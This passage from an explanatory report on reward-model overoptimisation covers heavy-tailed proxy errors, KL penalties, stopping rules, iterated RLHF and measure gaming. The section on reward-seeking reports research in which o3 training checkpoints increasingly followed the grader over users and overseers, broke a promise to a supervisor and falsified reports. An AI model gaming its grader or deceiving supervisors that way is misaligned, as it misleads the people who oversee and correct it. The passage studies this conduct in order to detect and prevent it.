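|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The target keeps rising, and its correlation with the proxy among the selected options slowly shrinks | Very weak |
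| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The target rises to a plateau | Weak |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | The target rises, then falls back to its unselected average | Strong |
| Unbounded below | Heaviest tail where the target is worst | The target can fall without limit | Infinite |

The differences come from how far an error carries a reply's score past the bar. When the bar is high, every reply needs a large error to clear it, and a worse reply needs a larger one. With normal errors, the overshoot tends to shrink as the error needed grows, so better replies still end up with higher scores. With exponential errors, the average overshoot is always the same, so the score no longer indicates which of the selected replies are better. With power-law errors, the average overshoot grows with the error needed, so the worst replies that clear the bar tend to have the highest scores. The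 correlation between score and quality among the selected replies can then fall to about −0.5.

A heavy tail in the error does less damage if the target's tail is even heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when both follow power laws and the target's tail is sufficiently heavier, the correlation between the measure and the target among the top options approaches 1.

For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and target. That means keeping the top 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, selection stays informative until roughly the top one in 50 billion. The suggested limit can also be far too cautious. In one of their examples, with power laws on both sides,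 it would have been about one in 256, but the target started to fall only at around one in four million. However high the correlation is, the makers therefore also need to know something about the tails to judge how strictly they can select.

### When a KL penalty fails to protect

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to keep a model away from extreme scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this may not work if the measure's error is heavy-tailed, meaning its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. The KL divergence depends on how often behaviour changes, but only logarithmically on how rare the new behaviour used to be. A model can therefore behave normally almost all the time, occasionally produce a reply whose score contains an enormous error, and incur only a small penalty.

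Suppose the starting model produces an error above t with probability 1/t³, and training raises the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred. The average score rises by more than 10 points, and the trained model diverges from the starting model by about 0.15 nats. If training instead raises the probability of errors above 100,000 to one in ten thousand, the average score still rises by more than 10 points, but the divergence is only 0.0024 nats. The average score can rise by any amount with almost no divergence if the errors are rare and large enough, and nearly all users will get the same replies as before.

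The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence. They worry more about developers who cap the divergence or keep adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence at a fixed value. Once the model reaches the cap, making rare errors more extreme can raise the score further, and a loss of quality elsewhere lowers the score only slightly.

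They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 replies from a chat model looked roughly normal, and so did one reward model's scores for random text. The other reward model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for text with unusually high scores found nothing easy to exploit. Using the best example 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out a heavy tail further out.

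Developers can rule out extreme rewards by bounding the reward, for instance by training on the predicted chance of approval, which lies between 0 and 1, instead of the raw score. This is a poor idea where extremes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would ignore huge gains and losses if its designers clipped the profits used as its reward.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the target, the target can rise without limit as the penalty weakens, but real errors are probably not independent. In one of their examples, the target is normally distributed and the proxy measures it exactly, except for options within one standard deviation of average, where the proxy has normal errors with twice the target's standard deviation. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from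 options near the average with large positive errors, so the expected target never rises far above average, however high the score. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the target fall in experiments with reward models.

### The rise and fall in an experiment

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of human judges, because asking people to judge replies at dozens of levels of optimisation would have been expensive. This "gold model" labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

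They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies and the proxy picks one, which gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. The best of 1,000 replies is about 6 nats from the starting model, and the best of 60,000 is about 10 nats. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gain R in the gold score followed these curves:

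$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. The researchers attribute β mainly to replies outside the range the proxy was trained on.

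The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000. When they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000, the formula predicted the new gold scores well, which is much better evidence than a good fit to old data. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable near the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence whether the language model being optimised had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL value that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

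At any given divergence, the gold score was about the same with the KL penalty as without it. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. It also allowed a higher proxy score at the same divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds, setting the penalty is another way of deciding when to stop.

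### Finding the peak

To find the peak of each curve, set its derivative to zero. For best-of-n the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning it is α − β − β ln d, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*$$

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. Solving ln n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25 gives n ≈ 1,400. Generating more replies than that would use more compute and make the chosen reply worse on average.

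The makers don't know α and β in advance but can estimate them from a few measurements. For reinforcement learning, R/d = α − β ln d, so R/d plotted against ln d is a straight line. If an audit measure shows a gain of 1.45 at 4 nats and 1.68 at 9 nats, then R/d is 0.725 at d = 2 and 0.56 at d = 3, which gives β ≈ 0.41, α ≈ 1.01 and a peak at about 19 nats. A small measurement error can move this estimated peak a lot. If the gain at 9 nats were 5% smaller, the peak would be at about 11 nats, and if it were 5% larger, at about 40.

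Fortunately, a rough estimate may be enough. If we measure the divergence as a multiple of its value at the peak, α and β cancel out, and every curve of the same type has the same shape:

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of the maximum gain, best-of-n | Share of the maximum gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
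| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping too early loses less of the possible gain than stopping too late by the same factor. If the makers think the peak is somewhere between 11 and 40 nats, they should stop near 11. If they stopped at 11 and the peak was at 40, they would still get 86% of the possible gain. If they went to 40 and the peak was at 11, they would get 68%, and replies would be getting worse.

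### What a synthetic judge can show about people

The gold model's labels were cheap and consistent, so the researchers could measure whole curves. Their experiment shows that overoptimisation can happen even with a consistent judge, because the proxy is an imperfect copy of the judge. But the gold model is itself an imperfect copy of human labellers, and labellers may pick replies that only appear to be what they want. Gao and colleagues call this additional source of overoptimisation the main limitation of their work.

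In one of their examples, the language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked a sentence about a pothole, which scored 0.55, so anyone relying on the gold score would have counted it as an improvement on the correct answer.

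The gold and proxy models also share an architecture and may share faults. If both overrate a confident tone, the gold score can keep rising after people have stopped benefiting, so the benefit to people may peak before the gold score does. The assistant's makers must also allow for the difference between users' approval and their later benefit. The shape of the curves is a reasonable starting guess, but the makers can't use the experiment's values of α and β, which come from models that are small by today's standards. They would have to fit their own values to an audit measure of what users gained.

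### A stopping rule for a known angle

The makers could also stop without seeing the target fall, if they can put an upper limit in advance on how wrong the proxy might be. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) express this limit as an angle between two reward functions, similar to Baker's angle between proxy and target. They describe a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later steps for less. The policy's total reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that situation. They remove the differences between the reward functions that no policy could affect, then measure the angle that remains. This angle is zero exactly when both functions rank all policies in the same order.

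The possible frequencies form a many-sided solid. Optimisation starts inside it and moves in the direction of the proxy. This also raises the true reward as long as the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is below 90°. When the path hits a wall, it follows the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. Each new wall turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk of lowering the true reward grows as the proxy is optimised harder.

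The same geometry provides the stopping rule. Suppose the makers know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. Once the path has turned by more than 90° − θ from the proxy's direction, the true reward could fall with every further step. They should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its maximum possible value. For θ = 30°, the threshold is half the maximum.

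Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids with up to 14 squares a side. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule and in none with it, but stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule guards against every true reward within the angle, so it often stops while the actual one is still rising. It also fails if the real angle is larger than the makers assumed. For a chatbot, calculating the frequencies exactly would be impossible, and estimating the angle would require expert judgements of the true reward. The rule makes most sense where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement.

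### When the proxy carries little information

If the makers can't bound the angle, they might ask how much the proxy could possibly know about what they want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a minimum number of bits for a proxy that rewards outcomes. In their model, behaviour chosen with no knowledge of the world is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. A very capable agent that maximises an arbitrary objective, by contrast, rearranges the world in ways that nobody wanted. For such an agent to reach a safety threshold s on average, the proxy must contain at least

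$$\frac{1}{p}\left[\,s\log_2\frac{s}{q} + (1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-q}\,\right]$$

bits of information about people's true preferences. Here q is roughly the value of perfectly pursuing an arbitrary objective (its mean plus half a standard deviation), and p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taken for the most attainable outcome. Dividing by p makes the requirement large because knowing one safe outcome isn't enough. If that outcome turns out to be unattainable, the agent needs another.

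With s = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. A choice between two replies conveys at most one bit, so people would have to make at least that many choices if these were the proxy's only source of information. That is a lot but may be feasible, and a reward model built on a language model also contains information from human writing. The requirement is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are far rarer. Marklund and colleagues think they are. As an illustration rather than a measurement, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that an agent might need millions or billions of alternatives.

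The proof also assumes that:

- the designers fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment
- the agent maximises that objective perfectly
- what people want is independent of what is attainable
- the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one says nothing about the others.

The assumption of independent values is particularly strong, because people who dislike one blackout will probably dislike a similar one. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with identical values, but still assume the groups are independent.

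They advise limiting the agent when the proxy is weak. They prove that for any number of bits, however small, some proxy and some positive level of optimisation pressure do better than uninformed behaviour, provided that some of the best uninformed policies are in fact better than others. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, supports moderate pressure but doesn't show how to find a suitable proxy or the right level.

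### When training changes what a model pursues

The fitted curves describe a language model that drifts towards high scores. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a proxy, which their own models were too weak to do. More recent models can reason about the grader, the automated process that scores their work. If a model acts on what it believes the grader rewards, its behaviour looks fine as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

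In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell these motives apart by training two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards, say, double quotation marks in code while users want single ones, and in the other the preferences are swapped. If both copies follow the grader's preference, the model is reward-seeking. When the researchers tested models they had trained to please a particular party, the method usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

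They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved during a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The increase was clear in some tests and small or uncertain in others. Behaviour in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

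A further test measured honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after reading the reverse. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A test that tempted the models to falsify reports showed the same pattern. These results come from one training run and from beliefs the researchers planted, so they don't show how often a released model would behave this way.

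Variety in training may encourage reward-seeking. A trick that works in only one kind of task is reinforced only there, but working out what the grader rewards is reinforced in all of them. With 100 kinds of task and 10 updates for each, the trick gets 10 updates and the general strategy gets 1,000. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. If real training works the same way, this is a problem for developers, who usually correct a model that has learned the wrong goal by adding cases where the proxy and the target differ. Højmark and colleagues point out that this correction may not work on a reward-seeker, which can anticipate what the grader will reward in the new cases too.

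A limit on divergence or a curve fitted to outcomes could miss this change entirely. Developers who save versions during training could run the paired-belief test on each one and treat a growing gap as a reason to stop before the estimated peak.

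## Updating the measure between rounds

An estimate of when to stop optimising applies to one fixed measure. When the assistant's makers reach that stopping point, they can end the optimisation, or collect new ratings, revise the reward model and continue. Keeping the old measure is cheaper, and its scores stay comparable from month to month. Revising it can correct errors that optimisation has exposed and add qualities the old measure left out, but the next round of optimisation will exploit whatever errors remain.

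### When a fixed measure must fail

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of attributes that people value. A robot receives a proxy that counts only some of them, and resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. They prove that the target ends up below any level one cares to name, whatever method the robot uses, if:

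- the proxy never changes and the robot pushes it all the way to its maximum
- moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable
- at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do that much damage.

The second condition holds, for example, if value and resource use both add up across attributes, every attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources per unit, and each attribute adds less value per unit of resources as there is more of it. The condition fails in Neth's example of a proxy that remains reliable, where a unit of y is always worth twice as much as a unit of x.

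Their illustration is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, so the target is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. With an invented starting point and a floor of zero for every attribute, optimisation would go like this:

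| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy was a good choice at the start, when the system had plenty of diversity and well-being and little of anything else, but it became a bad one because the system changed.

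### How often to update

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the designers can avoid the fall by changing the proxy in time. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. In the example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality, which the proxy rewards, and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, which it omits. By the third row of the table, the order has reversed, with 0.08 for the first pair and 0.13 for the second. If the designers now reward diversity and well-being instead, total value moves back towards 20.

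The target is certain to rise between updates as long as the proxy always covers the most sensitive attributes, the system doesn't waste resources, and it moves slowly enough that their ranking can't change before the next update. The guarantee ends when the most sensitive omitted attribute is as sensitive as those in the proxy. If the system can waste resources, it might destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one. Switching the system off immediately is then the only policy that is safe in the worst case.

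How often the measure needs updating depends on how fast the system changes and how quickly the designers learn what it has done. The assistant's makers release a version every month but phone users three months after each release, so by the time they hear about June's version, they have released three more. For the guarantee to hold, they would have to limit how much the assistant can change in three months rather than one.

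The designers also need to know the sensitivities, which depend on the target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell limit how many attributes a proxy can include, but let the designers choose any of them. In their example, however, community well-being is "extremely challenging to measure", so the designers may be unable to reward it in the next round. If so, they could use a rough estimate of well-being to decide when to stop, even if the estimate is too crude to optimise.

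### What the curves predict for several rounds

Where the proxy is a reward model, an update usually means collecting fresh comparisons of the current model's replies and training on those. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement-learning curve to this case. In one round, the gold score gains d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose the makers cover the same distance in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round then gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is

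$$R_k(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k)$$

The extra gain from updating is βd ln k. Updating doesn't change the α term, which includes the ordinary shortfall from noisy scores.

Setting the derivative α − β ln d + β ln k − β to zero gives the new peak:

$$d^* = k\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^* = k\,\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The distance to the peak and the gain at the peak both grow in proportion to the number of rounds, k, and the divergence grows in proportion to k². With the values estimated earlier from two audit measurements (α ≈ 1.01 and β ≈ 0.41), a single round peaks at about 19 nats with a gain of 1.8. Four rounds would peak at about 300 nats with a gain of 7, and twelve at about 2,700 nats with a gain of 21. If one unit is a standard deviation in the quality of replies, as in Gao and colleagues' gold scores, a year of monthly updates would improve the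 assistant by 21 standard deviations.

That is not believable. Gao and colleagues assume that α and β stay the same in every round, but the easiest improvements come first, so α should shrink. The model's replies may also become more alike during training, so that each comparison carries less information and β may grow. They also assume that distances add up, which is true only if every round moves the model in the same direction. If each round corrected the last one by moving at right angles to it, twelve rounds would cover only about three and a half times the distance of one. The formula also has the same infinitely steep start as the single-round curve, so dividing a fixed total distance into ever shorter rounds would make the predicted gain grow without limit. Gao and colleagues therefore say that the result can hold only up to some maximum k, which they leave for others to find.

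Even if the formula were right, it would describe only the gold score. If users like false reassurance, each month's fresh labels will give the assistant's makers a more accurate model of that preference.

### Four rounds in an experiment

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF and compared ways of passing information from one round to the next. A gold model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges. The language model had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, the current language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating human feedback. The gold model picked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model from the same base. They then optimised the language model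 for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated nearly every setting with eight random seeds, and one with four.

They varied three things:

- Data: the reward model learned from the newest comparisons only, from all comparisons so far, or from a sample of all rounds that was no larger than one round's data.
- Reward: the language model was optimised against the newest reward model, against the average or the minimum of the scores from all reward models so far, or against a single model made by averaging their weights.
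- Starting point: each round began from the original fine-tuned model, from the previous round's final model, or from a point between the previous round's start and finish.

Updating helped a great deal. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those divergences with every way of combining the data, provided training restarted from the original model. Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

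Part of that advantage may come from having more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had been trained on 4,000 comparisons and the others on 1,000 each. The model trained on an equal-sized sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the one trained on the newest comparisons alone, so old data seems to help mainly by adding to the total. Fresh data also helps. The reward model trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons was much more robust in round four than the first reward model, which was trained on the same number. The experiment had no setting where 4,000 comparisons were collected from the original model at once, so it can't show how much of the pooled result required repeated rounds.

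Combining reward models brought little benefit at 70 million parameters. By the fourth round at 160 million, using their average or minimum score gave results close to those from pooling the data.

The starting point for each round had the largest effect on the risk of failure. Restarting from the original model was most reliable. When each round continued from the last, the model overoptimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the model's replies, which limited how much later training could improve it. Starting from a point between the latest model and the original produced steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs. A better reward model in July may therefore be unable to repair an assistant damaged by training in June.

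For most methods the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. The average proxy and gold scores moved closer together with each round, but the mismatch between their full distributions still grew at high divergence in every round. The average gap alone would therefore have understated the mismatch.

These results don't directly test Gao and colleagues' formula, which describes many short rounds that each continue from the last. The best setting restarted from the original model each round, so distance never accumulated. The setting that did accumulate distance used long rounds that went well past the peak. Pooling also gave each reward model more data than the last, which should change β, and the researchers didn't fit α and β for each round. The experiment didn't include stopping each round early and continuing from there, which is the case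 where the formula's predictions are most optimistic.

### When retraining reinforces the error

Fresh data helps only if the reward model can learn from it correctly. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows how retraining a reward model on outputs from the model it is used to train can strengthen the errors that the trained model exploits. In the paper's small experiments, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

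A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reply of length x is worth 4x − x² to the user, so the best length is 2 and a reply of length 4 is worthless. The reward model can only give a fixed number of points φ per unit of length. After each round the makers retrain it on replies of the current length, with perfectly accurate labels, which gives φ = 4 − x. The retrained model scores current replies correctly in every round. At x = 3, for example, it gives them 3 points, which is their true value. But φ is positive whenever x is below 4, so each round makes replies longer until x reaches 4 and they have no value. Pooling the old data wouldn't help, because the earlier, shorter replies would raise φ.

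The steps ignore how the reward model will change in response. If training accounted for φ becoming 4 − x, it would maximise (4 − x)x, which is the true value, and stop at 2. Gauthier and colleagues derive the general version of the missing term, which measures how each output will shift the reward model's future scores once it is part of the training data. They add an approximation of this term as a penalty, and report better-aligned replies than standard repeated training gave on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model. Their correction relies on good labels. If raters overvalue long replies, training that anticipates their next labels will still produce long replies. A reward model that could represent the bend in the curve would also solve the problem in the example, which fits with Wolf and colleagues' better results from larger reward models.

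Some developers update the reward model even more often. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a method that makes light updates to the reward model while the language model is training, using feedback from the language model. This gives the language model less time to exploit any one error, but people can't supply new judgements that quickly.

The longest record from a real product is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 15 versions of Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team collected new conversations and retrained the reward models for each version. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased both the breadth and the depth of engagement in week-long randomised tests. The team kept each step small to avoid overfitting, and discarded comparisons between replies that differed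 too much in length or number of emojis so that the reward model wouldn't learn to reward those features. One reward model guided training, and a second, which compares two replies directly, helped choose between versions. The second can help identify a version that exploits quirks of the first, but both were trained on the same preference data and would share its errors.

The record shows that a team can keep raising a measure for more than a year if it keeps refreshing its reward models. It doesn't show that users benefited, because the stated goal was engagement. Nie and colleagues also didn't run a version with an old reward model for comparison.

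### Managers who learned each new rule

People adapt to revised measures as well, and the American job-training programme for poor and unemployed adults is an unusually well-documented case. Its goal was to raise trainees' long-term earnings. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, follow two decades of attempts to measure this, during which the Department of Labor repeatedly changed the rules for local training centres:

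| Rule | How centres responded |
|---|---|
| Before 1982: record employment on the day a centre closes a trainee's case | Centres kept unemployed trainees on the books, some for two or three years after last contact |
| From 1982: close the case within 90 days of the last training | Centres closed the cases of employed trainees at once, and waited up to 90 days for the others to find work |
| From 1990: record employment and earnings over the three months after closing | Many centres watched and supported trainees until the third month, then stopped |
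| From 2000: follow trainees for six months, compare earnings before and after, and survey trainees and employers | Not yet studied in 2003 |

The 90-day rule removed the worst abuse, but centres could still choose the date on which they closed a case. Without that choice, reported employment rates would have been about 20% lower. Centres also chose which financial year to put their failures in. If a centre was well above its standard, or too far below to reach it, it closed the cases of its unemployed trainees before the year ended so that they wouldn't count against the next year. This affected more than the reported figures, since the centres that did it most produced the smallest earnings gains per trainee.

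The three-month follow-up was meant to encourage lasting results. In a 1994 survey of centres, nine of the eleven administrators who answered the relevant questions said case managers now monitored trainees through the follow-up period. Some centres offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, and some pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. One centre phoned trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. All said they had no further contact with trainees after the follow-up period. Some of this help may have led to lasting jobs, but Courty and Marschke suspect that the rule partly just extended the centres' attention by three months.

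They still regard the revisions as improvements, and the evidence mostly supports that view. Each rule stopped an abuse that the previous one had allowed, although a major revision took eight to ten years. They also suggest measuring employment on a random day within a long window, so that centres can't prepare for the date. The assistant's makers could do the same by phoning users at a random time between two and four months after a chat. If the product team knew that the call came on day 90, it might be tempted to send users a reminder on day 85 to improve the results.

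A companion article, *Dynamics of Performance-Measurement Systems* (Courty and Marschke, 2003), models the cycle as a process in which organisations discover gaming over time. This implies that an organisation can find out how easily people can game a measure only by putting it into use.

### Measures that wear out

A measure can lose its value even if nobody cheats. Meyer (2003), in *The running down of performance measures*, argues that people get better at whatever is measured, and that this usually shrinks the differences between performers, so the measure can no longer separate good from bad. Suppose the true quality of candidate versions of the assistant has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the ratings add noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. Quality then accounts for 80% of the variance in scores. If every candidate improves and the spread in quality falls to 0.5 points,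 that share drops to 20%, and the top-rated version owes its position mostly to luck. More ratings would reduce the noise, but harder questions might restore the differences with less effort.

Wear and gaming can look alike to an outside observer. In *Learning to Game the System*, Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos (2020) cite General Electric's peer reviews, which distinguished good managers from bad ones for a few years, until employees learned to arrange good ratings for everyone.

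Their own model is about when a firm should replace a measure that workers are learning to game. A worker has two equally important tasks, and the current measure is more sensitive to one of them, but nobody knows which. A worker who neglects one task and gets away with it has evidence that the measure is less sensitive to that task. The firm can pay to introduce a new measure, which makes that evidence worthless. If both sides care enough about the future, ordinary bonuses are sufficient and the firm should never replace the measure. If they care too little, no incentive works. If they are in between and replacement isn't too expensive, the firm should replace the measure at random, with the same probability in every period, without waiting to see any gaming. The worker then has little to gain from experimenting. If workers mostly learn a measure's weaknesses just by working under it, a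 fixed schedule can be better, because random replacement no longer deters anything.

In the assistant's case, deterrence matters mainly for people, such as sellers who plant ratings or a product team with a bonus. An ordinary training run adjusts the model to the current scores, regardless of whether a trick will still work next month. Replacing the measure can still help by making old tricks useless. For that purpose, a schedule based on how fast the assistant changes makes more sense than a random one.

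People also hold back when good results lead to a higher standard in the next round, which economists call the ratchet effect. In Kaarbøe and Olsen's two-period model, each extra unit of measured performance raises the principal's estimate of the agent's ability by ρ. The principal then expects the agent to earn next year's bonus more easily and cuts fixed pay for that year by b₂ρ, where b₂ is that year's reward per unit. With a reward of 0.6 per unit in both years and ρ = 0.5, an extra unit earns 0.6 now but lowers next year's pay by 0.3, so the incentive is half as strong as it looks. A good reputation can offset this if it brings better offers from elsewhere.

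The ratchet does more damage when it responds to the true outcome. In the same model, an agent who expects tougher terms after a good true outcome shifts effort away from producing it, and the principal may have to compensate with a stronger reward on the distorted measure. The assistant's makers should therefore be wary of using good results from the three-month calls to set the product team's quota for the next quarter.

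A milder ratchet can arise even when no one acts strategically. If each release has to beat the highest rating so far, it also has to beat any luck that raised that rating, so the makers will increasingly select for luck. They can avoid this by rating the old version again alongside the new one, on the same questions.

### A procedure for each update

The makers should keep all earlier comparisons, since pooling them worked best in the four-round experiment, and save every model and reward model. They should also keep the audit questions the same from round to round. If they revise the proxy and the audit together, they can't tell whether the assistant has changed or only the way they measure it. They can add new audit questions at the end of the call.

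Most of the new labels should go to replies from the current version, especially those with the highest scores, where exploited errors are most likely. Some should go to replies that are longer, warmer or more cautious than the assistant now writes, because a reward model can score current replies correctly and still reward changes that make them worse. A sample of old comparisons is also worth relabelling. If today's raters often disagree with the old labels, pooling old and new labels would train the reward model on an average of two standards. Before collecting any labels, the makers can repeat the ranking of neglected qualities and ask raters about those near the bottom.

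Restarting from the original model is the safest default, though it discards useful progress and requires more training. To build on earlier rounds, the makers should start from the last version that the audit measure showed was still improving, even if later versions have better ratings. For the assistant, this will usually be a version at least three months old. They should also stop each round before its estimated peak, because new labels may not repair a model that has been optimised too far.

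To test whether updating the reward model helped, developers can train two versions of the model from the same starting point, one with the old reward model and one with the new, until both reach the same KL divergence from that starting point. They can then compare the two versions on the audit measure and check how well the new reward model predicts fresh ratings of high-scoring replies.

| Prediction of fresh ratings | Audit measure, new against old | Likely reason | Next step |
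|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Better | The old reward model was out of date | Continue with short rounds |
| Poor | No better | Too little data, or too simple a reward model | Collect more comparisons or use a larger reward model |
| Good | No better, or worse | Ratings don't reflect what helps users, or little improvement is left | Change what raters judge, or stop |

One disappointing comparison may be due to chance, but if two or three refreshes in a row bring no detectable gain on the audit measure while ratings keep rising, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to help.

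## Checking whether the system changes what it is measured on

New labels can't fix a measure if the assistant is changing the people who supply them. People who get soothing replies every day may come to expect them, and people who find such replies irritating may leave. The next month's ratings then reflect different tastes and a different mix of users, so they can rise without anyone being better off. The methods so far don't account for this, because they treat users as fixed while the assistant changes from month to month.

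### When each version shapes the next round's data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. If a bank judges an applicant risky, for example, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people have reacted to a model with settings θ. Retraining fits the next model to the data that the last one produced:

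$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

where the loss ℓ is the model's error on a data point Z.

In the paper's simplest example, the observed mean is 1 + εθ. For the assistant, let θ be the warmth of its replies and ε be 0.5. Users who have never tried the assistant like a warmth of 1, and each unit they get used to raises their ideal by half a unit. The makers start at 0 and set each month's warmth to whatever users liked best the month before:

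| Month | Warmth of the assistant | Warmth users like once they adjust | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.125 |

The warmth approaches 2, where users like exactly what they get. Every new version fits its training data perfectly, so the fit gives no sign that the assistant is changing what its users like. This change is visible in the gap, but only after release.

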